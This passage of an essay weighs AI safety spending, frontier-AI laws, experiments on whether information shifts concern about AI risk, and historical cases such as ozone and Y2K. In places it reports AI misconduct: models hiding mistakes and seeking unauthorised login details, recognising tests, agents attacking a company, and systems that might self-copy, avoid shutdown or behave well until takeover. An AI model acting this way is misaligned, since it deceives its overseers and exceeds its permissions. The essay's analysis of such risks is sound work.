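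After reading the public version of the prospectus, thezvi thought that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, and that it would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. That was a reasonable reading of a document written to attract investors. But Anthropic acted alone when it delayed its next model's training by six weeks, as Amodei disclosed in November 2026. The company had given up its binding promise to pause, then voluntarily made a smaller sacrifice. The delay is better evidence that Anthropic takes the risk seriously than the old promise was, though nobody can count on the company to delay training again.

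Looser promises have spread widely. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. The report also warns that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A company might follow its framework fully and still miss the danger if the framework depends on tests that the model can recognise.

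### Rules that bind

Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management by AI companies was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of it into law. The European Union's AI Act goes furthest, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce risks that could spread across society, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, examine a model itself, restrict it or order it off the market, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The maximum fine for Anthropic, whose revenue was about $35 billion in the year to September 2026, would be roughly $1 billion. The Act doesn't set a maximum probability of catastrophe, so its effect depends largely on how strictly the Commission judges the companies' own assessments.

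American states have mainly required disclosure. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic takes in every 15 minutes. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Under both laws, companies still decide how much risk to accept and can release a model without the state's approval.

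Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports such state laws but argues that transparency "alone is no longer sufficient" and that governments need to do more. A company loses little by writing this in a policy paper, so lobbying for a law that would bind both it and its rivals would be better evidence that it takes AI risk seriously.

The federal government has had more power in practice than statutes give it. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release its GPT-5.6 model to the public yet, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would approve access customer by customer. Hashim welcomed the intervention but noted that the government had not defined what makes a model safe to release. The intervention did impose a burden on a frontier developer, which most AI laws have yet to do. However, the stated concern was hacking, and the lack of a standard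 also leaves the administration free to approve releases at its own discretion.

A bill introduced in July, the Frontier Act, would give the government a clearer power to suspend a model's development or release if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss just made the case for export controls* reported the bill the same week Chris Fall resigned as head of CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, after only three months. His departure alone is weak evidence of neglect, since officials resign for many reasons. But using the power well would require staff who can tell when a model should be suspended, and testing bodies must compete for them with companies that pay far more.

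Incident reporting remains patchy even where companies cooperate. In September OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models behaved in unexpected or worrying ways, including hiding mistakes and seeking login details they had no permission to use. Scripps News noted that OpenAI disclosed them under its own voluntary scheme, because the industry has no common disclosure standard. The White House accord that six technology companies signed that month is also voluntary.

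### Measured against the yardsticks

Even if present spending is $14 billion a year, which is a generous estimate, it is less than a 150th of what Jones's equations justify for someone who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 5%. By the same equations, spending is already too high for someone who puts that chance at 1% and counts only people alive today.

| Record | Latest figure | What the cost-benefit yardsticks recommend |
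|---|---|---|
| Safety's share of Anthropic's computing | 6% of research computing in one week, about 4% of the total | No fixed share; in Gan's model, about 15% of the total cuts the risk substantially |
| Safety computing, if every frontier developer matched Anthropic | Roughly $14 billion a year, 0.05% of US GDP | Nothing at a 1% risk, 8.3% of GDP at a 5% risk (Jones, with ten years' costs counted) |
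| Safety grants from Open Philanthropy | $46 million in 2023 | No separate level; grants count towards the same total |
| People working on the main challenges from AI | A few thousand | Hire until another researcher costs more than the risk they remove is worth, which nobody has measured |
| Share of AI papers about safety | 1–3%, in 2023 or earlier | None |
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge | 20% of the computing it had then, over four years; team disbanded in 2024 | A share of current computing, adjusted as the risk and the value of research change |
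| Anthropic's pause policy | No pause without a significant lead | Stop before transformative AI if the risk exceeds 0.28% (Growiec and Prettner's baseline) |
| Laws in the EU, California and New York | Duties to assess or disclose risks, with no maximum probability of catastrophe | The same 0.28% limit, applied to every developer |

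## Experiments on whether information changes concern or conduct

Many people who want more effort on AI safety hope that others will make that effort once they understand the danger. Researchers have tested parts of this idea with headlines, essays, a public talk and weeks of debate. People who knew little about the subject tended to become more worried, while those who had already thought about it barely changed their level of concern. Most of these studies didn't check what participants did afterwards.

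### Do stories about extinction distract people?

A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, repeated the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this objection in three experiments with 10,800 people, and registered their hypotheses beforehand. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short summary. Others read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various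 outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

The extinction headlines made people take extinction a little more seriously. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points in the first experiment (3,000 Americans, February 2024) and 0.25 in the third (4,800 Americans, June 2024). The average would rise by that much if about one reader in four moved up one step. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, but the 0.31-point rise on it could have been due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the many tests they ran.

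They found no consistent fall in concern about present harms. In the second experiment, with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This was the strongest sign of distraction, but it just missed the usual threshold for significance after the same allowance. In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, with a plausible range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the earlier one looks unlikely.

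Reading five headlines about extinction therefore doesn't seem to make people care less about bias or job losses. But nobody in the experiment had to give up an article on deepfakes to read one on extinction. Newspapers, funders and parliaments do have to make such choices, because they have limited space, money and time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. Hoes also qualified the finding, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

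Critics who think institutions are distracted need an argument with more causal steps. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct one in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, which then draw attention away from present harms. They offer a simpler explanation for the link between extinction talk and investment, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment made more people worry about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't show which explanation is right.

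### Eight weeks of debate

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that gave people far more argument to respond to than a headline does. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were worried about it. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. The participants argued on an online forum and in video calls, where each had to summarise the other side's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

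The institute asked for the probability that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a near-total collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, although their mean fell slightly. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%.

The debate accounted for little of even this small change. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of the six said this was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. These three believed that taking the risk seriously reduces it, but their belief isn't evidence that it does.

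Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the two groups still disagreed, since by the end each could state the other's best arguments much as the other would have. Some of their other forecasts were also close. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, such as by causing extinction or halving the population, and the median worried participant gave 40%.

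The two groups disagreed much more about speed. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and they distrusted long chains of theory. The worried group started from the fact that other large animals have often died out when humans arrived.

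The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents' estimates from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points on average, or by about 5%. The worried group's other leading cruxes tended to be about progress in alignment research, and the sceptics' about lethal technologies and AI that visibly sought power. AI's economic effects over the next few years, a popular topic in such debates, would have changed few minds in either group.

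The 5% averages over answers that would change people's minds a lot and answers that would change them very little. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sceptic who starts at 1% and thinks an alarming discovery has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate rises to about 3.4%, and if it doesn't, her estimate falls to about 0.4%. The weighted average is still 1%, because someone who expects to become more worried should already be more worried. Her expected change can therefore be small even though the discovery would more than triple her estimate. But even then, her estimate would be far below the worried group's 20%.

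The project had only 22 participants, and the institute chose them because they disagreed strongly, so it doesn't show that argument never works. But it suggests that better arguments alone won't bring well-informed people to agree, because both sides already understood the arguments. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are much closer to such a demonstration than anything available in 2023.

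People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe may still agree on what to do. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying calls for the same policy response as a 25% chance. A strict limit on tolerable risk supports that view, but a cost-benefit test like Jones's doesn't.

### Newcomers and researchers

People who know less about AI risk seem easier to persuade. At the Harvard event whose audience gave such high estimates, Nate Soares gave a short talk and then took questions from a moderator and the audience, for about an hour in all. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people who completed the survey both before and after. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the mean rose by only about six percentage points and most people stayed in the same range. Of the 15 who had known a little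 about the subject, nine gave a higher range afterwards and none gave a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts gave a higher range, and two gave a lower one.

Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-wrote the study of his own talk. The study had no comparison group. People who have just heard a speaker argue that AI will kill everyone may also feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. The study ended with the event, so it can't show whether the newcomers were still more worried a month later.

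A randomised experiment on AI experts, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), found less change in opinion. Each expert read one of four texts. Three were warnings about danger: an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment, an older essay by Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, and a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a *WIRED* article about preventing misuse of AI, didn't mention extinction. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and very different texts had similar effects.

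The small sample is at least as good an explanation as Field's suggestion that experts hold settled worldviews and resist changing them. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a shift of half a point on its five-point scale.

Field also suggests that many sceptics don't know the research on alignment, in which case teaching them might change their minds. The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. The abstract says that 21% of experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results this figure counts those who knew the idea well or fairly well. Experts who knew it better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Some of them may also have learned the idea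 because they were already worried.

In the 2022 pilot study *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed several introductions to AI safety to about 28 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The participants preferred technical pieces, usually by other machine-learning researchers, to philosophical ones. This can help someone choose what to send a sceptical colleague, but researchers can like an article without changing their minds.

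A long conversation may have more effect than an article. Gates also interviewed 97 AI researchers about advanced AI and its risks. *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* reports that, five to six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. There was no comparison group, so it's unclear how many would have changed their views anyway, particularly in a field moving so fast.

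### From worry to action

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time, from a set of 18, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Each person did this 15 times. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk ranked lowest.

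This method only ranks messages, so the ones about existential risk could have come last and still have moved many people. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which could also cause a catastrophe, did better than those about existential risk, so the ranking doesn't mean that people ignore large disasters. People may be put off more by the vagueness of the danger than by its scale. If so, the break-ins of 2026 may have made warnings about losing control of AI more persuasive than they were in 2025.

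Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to talk about jobs and children, and hope that this will create public demand for rules on AI's larger risks. It might, but as with data centres, a government could satisfy many voters worried about jobs and children without addressing the larger risks, for instance through retraining schemes and age limits for chatbots. The team's own focus groups also give reason for doubt. People who cared deeply about jobs rarely saw the threat to their own jobs as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

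A person who picks a message in a survey hasn't signed or paid for anything. Hoes and Gilardi included signing a petition among their outcomes, but their main article reports only the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact. Newer work also usually measures attitudes. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment that compares people's views before and after they read a set of articles, and uses a "Doomsday" set to check that one reading session can shift opinion at all.

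| Study | What participants did | Last measurement | Evidence on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Read five headlines | Just after reading | Petition signing, with no result in the main article |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Debated for eight weeks | End of the project | None |
| Harvard event | Heard a talk and a discussion | End of the event | None |
| Field | Read one text | Just after reading | None |
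| Interviews with 97 researchers | Discussed AI risk with Gates | Five to six months later | Researchers' own accounts only |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Compared 18 messages | During the survey | Stated willingness to act |

None of these studies measured a donation, a letter to a legislator or any other sacrifice, and none linked greater concern to a lower risk of catastrophe. An experiment could hardly establish that link, because nobody can measure the risk directly, but it could test whether concern leads people to make sacrifices. Researchers could give each participant $20 after the reading and see how much they donate to safety research. They could also brief a random half of legislators' offices and compare the two groups' votes a year later. The second study would be slow and have few subjects, but legislators' votes affect what AI companies must do far more than survey respondents'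 worry does.

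## Case histories of earlier dangers

Researchers cannot alarm a whole society as an experiment to see how it responds, but they can study earlier warnings. Scientists and engineers have warned the world about damage to the ozone layer, the year 2000 computer problem, genetic engineering and pandemics. The records of these four cases show what people gave up in response and, in part, what they gained.

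### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone. Ozone shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The American government acted before anyone had observed such a loss. According to IFLScience's *Without acting on ozone depletion things would have been even worse*, the Carter administration ordered companies to replace CFCs where simple substitutes existed, and stepped up research into alternatives for other uses.

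In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station was thinning sharply each spring. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) gives the lowest reading as 194 Dobson units (a measure of the ozone overhead) in 1979 and 124 in 1985. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty limiting production of CFCs and similar gases. *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements* says that the discovery of the hole led to the treaty's rapid adoption. The discovery probably helped a good deal, but governments had already agreed on a framework convention in March 1985, before the Antarctic results were published. Scientists were still arguing about what had caused the hole when governments signed the Protocol.

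*Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020) describes how governments turned a treaty requiring small cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals into a total phase-out. By 2009, 35 years after the first warning, they had eliminated 98% of the consumption they had agreed to end.

The Government of Canada (1997) put the worldwide cost from 1987 to 2060 at $235 billion and the benefits at $459 billion, excluding health benefits. These seem to be Canadian dollars, because Down To Earth's *The road ahead* gives the benefits in an Environment Canada study as US$330 billion, which was worth about C$459 billion in 1997. The cost would then be about US$170 billion, or a little over US$2 billion a year. Chemical companies and their customers paid most of it. Rich countries set up a fund to help poorer ones, though Down To Earth complained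 that developing countries still bore the cost of switching to substitutes.

Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, compared two runs of a computer model of the atmosphere. The first used measured levels of ozone-destroying gases and closely matched the observed ozone. The second assumed that production of these gases had grown by 3% a year after 1987. In the second run, the Antarctic hole was 40% larger by 2013, and a deep hole opened over the Arctic in the spring of 2011. Sunburning ultraviolet light was 8–12% stronger in the most populated parts of Australia and New Zealand, and over 14% stronger in Britain.

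The assumed 3% growth in emissions is the weak point. Chipperfield and colleagues think it unlikely that emissions would have grown unchecked until the middle of this century while the damage mounted, although earlier and more frightening studies assumed this. Their own simulation ends in 2013, so it depends less on that assumption, but it still compares the treaty with no action at all. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that many countries would have made the early cuts anyway for their own benefit. If they were right, the model overstates the effect of the treaty more than the effect of concern about ozone, because concern also led countries to make cuts on their own.

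Self-interest seems to explain much of how governments responded to ozone depletion and climate change. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) argues that cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if it acted alone, whereas cutting greenhouse gases alone would have achieved little. *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Orszag and Dinan, 2008) summarises Sunstein's contrast with Britain, which was reluctant to limit CFCs but later supported limits on greenhouse gases. So neither government was simply more serious about the environment than the other.

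### The year 2000 problem

Early programmers saved scarce memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer engineer, recalled raising this at IBM in 1977, when managers told him to relax because the date was 23 years away. His 1993 article "Doomsday 2000" brought the problem to wide attention, and most large organisations made most of the repairs in the second half of the 1990s.

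The consultancy Gartner forecast that fixing the Y2K bug would cost $300–600 billion worldwide. The US Department of Commerce put the American cost at about $100 billion, or roughly 1% of one year's GDP. If Gartner was even nearly right, the world spent more on Y2K than it will have spent on protecting the ozone layer by 2060. Companies and governments mostly paid to repair their own systems, and they would have suffered much of the damage themselves if they hadn't.

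Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Critics soon pointed out that Italy, Russia and South Korea had spent far less on Y2K repairs than the United States or Britain and had few failures either. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued that small firms which had done almost nothing were also unharmed, and that fixing many systems after they failed would have been cheaper.

Defenders of the spending reply that those countries relied less on old, custom-written software, used standard programs that American companies had already repaired, and could copy methods that others had paid to develop. Some of the systems that engineers missed failed. In Sheffield, a hospital computer with the date fault miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. The evidence is mixed, but I think the repairs to old systems in banks, hospitals and power companies were probably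 worth the money, and a good part of the other spending probably wasn't. Nobody has managed to put a figure on either part.

The dispute is hard to settle because of the *preparedness paradox*, in which a successful response removes the evidence that it was needed. People see no disaster and conclude that there was never any danger. But the paradox also gives an excuse to anyone who raises a false alarm, since nothing goes wrong whether a fault was repaired or was harmless all along. Telling the two cases apart takes evidence beyond the outcome, such as a comparable group that did nothing or a measurement of the danger itself.

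Ozone researchers track chemical levels and the weather as well as the size of the Antarctic hole, which helps them judge whether the treaty is working. At 10.5 million square miles, the September 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, which could easily look like proof that the treaty had failed. An unusually strong polar vortex accounts for much of its size. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) quotes Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, as saying that the hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000. NASA reports that scientists expect a full recovery in the 2070s.

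### Recombinant DNA

Biologists responded much faster to a danger of their own making. In July 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety guidelines, which called for riskier experiments to use more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of this research, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

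Researchers had to delay experiments and use special laboratories, and nobody seems to have calculated the total burden. Many later thought they had overestimated the hazard, and James Watson regretted signing the 1974 letter. The National Institutes of Health began relaxing the rules within a few years. In 2008, Berg wrote that countless experiments since had caused no known harm to public health.

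This is better evidence of a false alarm than the quiet New Year of 2000, because regulators loosened the precautions step by step and no accident followed. Testing precautions this way is reasonable only when the first accident would probably be small, so a developer can't drop its safeguards against losing control of a superintelligent system to find out whether it needed them. The 1974 pause also lasted only about seven months, and a short pause to study an unknown hazard can be sensible even if the hazard turns out to be slight.

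*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) reports that an earlier study by Katja Grace found similarities between the concerns at Asilomar and those about AI, including the novelty of the risks and the difficulty of reasoning about them. The money involved differs greatly. When biologists agreed to pause research in 1974, hardly anybody sold products made with recombinant DNA, so no company lost its market. The agreement influenced only people who cared about their colleagues' opinion or needed the same grants. In the same decade, the Soviet Union was building a secret weapons programme that used genetic engineering.

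### Pandemics before Covid-19

Before Covid-19, hardly anyone disputed that a severe pandemic would come. Virologists and the World Health Organization (WHO) had warned of one for years, and outbreaks of SARS in 2003, swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014 reinforced the warning. In 2016 an international commission asked governments for an extra $4.5 billion a year for preparedness, and estimated that pandemics would cost an average of about $60 billion a year. Governments provided far less than it asked for. In September 2019, about three months before the first known cases of Covid-19, a board set up by the WHO and the World Bank warned that a fast-spreading respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people.

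The WHO estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years. The International Monetary Fund put the lost output at $13.8 trillion through 2024. If the commission's programme had reduced that loss by 1%, the savings would have covered its cost for thirty years.

It is uncertain whether better preparation would have reduced deaths from COVID-19. An international index published in October 2019 ranked the United States as the best-prepared country in the world, but it went on to have one of the highest death rates of any rich country. South Korea did much better in the first two years. After an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, killed 38 people there in 2015, the government changed its laws and arranged for rapid testing. The two countries differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that preparation made the difference. It suggests that a small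 disaster at home can prompt a government to act when years of warnings from abroad have not.

On the four steps of seriousness, most governments believed a pandemic was a risk and many worried about it, but they ranked it low and gave up little to reduce it. Taxpayers would have had to fund the preparations, while the pandemic harmed the whole world.

### What separated action from inaction

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the success on ozone to a clear scientific consensus, alternative technologies and financial arrangements that made the deal acceptable to poorer countries. Solomon and colleagues mention that the sources were few enough to manage and that companies could profit from alternatives. The ozone hole also made the harm visible while people could still undo it. The other three cases meet these conditions less fully.

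| Condition | Ozone | Year 2000 problem | Recombinant DNA | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A measurable signal | Ozone and chlorine levels | Faults that appeared when testers set a clock forward | None | Outbreaks, but no date for the next big one |
| Cheap substitutes | Early for sprays, later for other uses | None, but engineers knew how to make repairs | Weakened bacteria, safer laboratories | Stockpiles and testing, but nothing to replace ordinary contact between people |
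| Few firms to regulate | A small number of chemical producers | No, a vast number of owners | Few laboratories, many with the same funder | No, nearly 200 governments |
| Harm visible before it was irreversible | Yes | A few early failures | No | Yes, in smaller outbreaks |
| Costly action | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little |

Biologists acted without any measurable signal or visible harm. A great many computer owners repaired their systems without a treaty. Governments had seen several outbreaks and could have prepared cheaply, but mostly didn't. So even in this small sample, none of the four conditions was both necessary and sufficient.

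These cases fit another condition at least as well, that those who pay for prevention should soon benefit from it. A bank that repaired its computers protected its own accounts by a known date. The United States protected its own citizens when it cut CFCs. A health minister who stockpiles masks spends money that voters would like to see go to hospitals now, and will have left office if a pandemic comes ten years later.

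### How AI compares

Researchers can measure some things about AI, such as how long a task a model can complete or how often it breaks rules in a test. But they have no equivalent of chlorine in the ozone case, a single quantity with a well-understood link to the damage. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) describes modern AI systems as often being black boxes that behave in ways nobody anticipated. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. However, the ozone evidence looks clearer now than it did at the time. The scientists of the 1970s hadn't predicted the Antarctic hole, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol before researchers had agreed on the hole's cause. The ozone negotiators therefore acted without the full scientific consensus that some people want before governments restrict AI.

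The lack of a good substitute is a bigger problem. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for an international body to halt the unchecked advance of the most capable AI, cites the replacement of CFCs as a precedent and says the plan would leave most current AI development alone. Weaker or more specialised systems could supply many of the benefits people want from AI, such as help with drug design. But a company that gives up its most capable model loses the capability that customers and armies pay for, whereas a refrigerator with a new coolant keeps food just as cold. Alignment research might one day produce a true substitute, a system that is both safe and equally capable. Nobody can order a switch to such a system today, in the way the Carter administration could order a switch to a different spray can. Substitutes can also bring new dangers. Many manufacturers replaced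 CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases, and governments had to amend the Montreal Protocol in 2016 to control them.

AI seems to meet the condition of having few firms to regulate. Only a handful of frontier developers train the most capable models, and they depend on a few makers of advanced chips and on data centres too big to hide. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* argues that AI nevertheless has far lower barriers to entry than nuclear technology, because copying a model costs little once its developer releases the *weights*, the numbers that make it work. Regulators can probably control who first trains a frontier model, but they have much less control over who runs a similar model a few years later, when training has become cheaper or someone has published the weights.

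Cheating on an AI treaty would also be harder to detect than cheating on the ozone treaty. In the 2010s, monitoring stations found that emissions of one CFC had risen by about 30%. Solomon and colleagues say only new production in violation of the treaty could explain the rise. The stations could detect it because the gas had mixed into air that anyone could sample. Inspectors may be able to find a large secret data centre by its electricity use, but they can't tell from outside what its chips are computing.

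The AI break-ins of 2026 served as a warning because they caused visible harm that people could survive and study. Optimists can reasonably expect more failures of this kind before any catastrophe, since weaker systems come first. Pessimists answer that a system capable of taking control might behave well until it was too late to stop it, so a run of small, repairable failures would not guarantee that the large one is repairable. The ozone case gives them some support, because avoiding a worse outcome was partly luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that if industry had used bromine compounds instead of chlorine compounds, a catastrophic ozone hole could have opened everywhere in the 1970s, before anyone was ready to understand it.

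Whether those who accept limits on AI would benefit depends on who else is close to building the same thing. The United States has several of the leading developers, so for now it could remove a large part of the danger to its own citizens by restricting them, much as it did by restricting CFCs. If foreign developers would catch up within a year or two, the benefit would be brief and the lost advantage might last. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* attributes the failure of climate agreements partly to incentives of this kind. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also warns that AI affects competition more immediately than climate change does, moves faster and involves more kinds of organisation.

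Speed may matter most. It took 13 years to get from the first ozone warning to a treaty, and another 22 to carry the treaty out almost fully. If AI followed the same schedule, starting from the one-sentence statement on AI risk of May 2023, a treaty would come in 2036 and be almost fully carried out in 2058. The median AI researcher gives even odds that machines will outdo people at every task by 2042, which falls between those two dates.

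### What four cases can't prove

Four cases can't establish which conditions matter, because there are more plausible conditions than cases. One could probably find a different set of five conditions that fits just as well. The cases also can't be used to estimate the probability that concern about AI will lead to action, or that action will work.

Case histories also suffer from a selection problem. Writers remember ozone and Asilomar because those warnings led to action, and the pandemic warnings because a disaster followed. They mostly forget warnings that people ignored without consequence. No case history can include a warning that failed to prevent human extinction, because nobody would be alive to write it.

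A fifth case, leaded petrol, shows how much the conclusion depends on which cases are chosen. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* also cites the switch to unleaded petrol as a policy success. Leaded petrol met all four of the original conditions. Few companies made the additive, doctors could measure lead in the body, ethanol was available as an alternative, and refinery workers died of lead poisoning in 1924, when hardly any cars used the fuel. Yet the United States didn't begin to phase it out until the 1970s, and the last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021. A fairer test would list all the serious warnings that scientists published in, say, 1970, regardless of what happened next, and count how many led to action and how many turned out to be right.

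## The AI incidents of 2026 and the response to them

Many people hope that a *warning shot*, a visible but limited AI failure, will make companies and governments act before a larger one, as MERS did in South Korea. The idea had its first serious test in July 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked another company while OpenAI was testing them. Over the next five months, developers paused some of their work for days or weeks at a time, and Congress passed no law on the safety of frontier models.

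### Fire alarms and warning shots

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event would make it socially acceptable to be alarmed about AI. He cited a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in 38% of the groups. A student who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it 10% of the time. People saw that the others were calm and doubted their own judgment, or were afraid of looking foolish.

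A fire alarm is often weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but people leave the building when it rings. Yudkowsky thought this was because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He expected AGI to have no such alarm, because experts don't agree on which achievement would show that it is close. Even inventors can misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later.

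*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an online explainer, lists achievements that people once proposed as signs that AGI was near, such as winning at chess or Go, passing a Turing test and creating art. AI systems have since done all of these, and few people concluded that AGI was near. This fits Yudkowsky's prediction, but their reaction may also have been reasonable. Those who stayed calm when a computer beat the world chess champion were right, because it could only play chess.

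The explainer distinguishes a fire alarm, which would show that AGI is near, from a warning shot, such as an AI trying to break out of a lab. An AI could do that long before AGI exists, so the July attack can't refute what Yudkowsky wrote about signs of AGI. But if people wait for one another before they react to smoke, they would probably do the same after a warning shot, and the events of 2026 are evidence about whether they do.

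The rival view is that people ignore AI risk mainly because it has been theoretical, and will act once the problems are plainly real. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate said roughly this about themselves. Phil Aroneanu, who runs Irreplaceable, a group that campaigns to halt all frontier AI development, expects the change to be sudden. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), he said that even people who want to let the industry operate freely know that their position isn't tenable, and that when it breaks it will "break dramatically". He may be biased towards expecting success, but his prediction is compatible with Yudkowsky's account of people's psychology. If many people are privately worried and each is waiting for the others, a few who speak up could quickly lead many more to do the same.

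A warning shot may also be too small to matter. Stuart Russell has said the head of an AI company told him privately that governments would not step in before a disaster on the scale of the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident. In NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he said this executive regarded such a disaster as the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Russell tells the same story and adds that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would stop only if everyone else agreed to.

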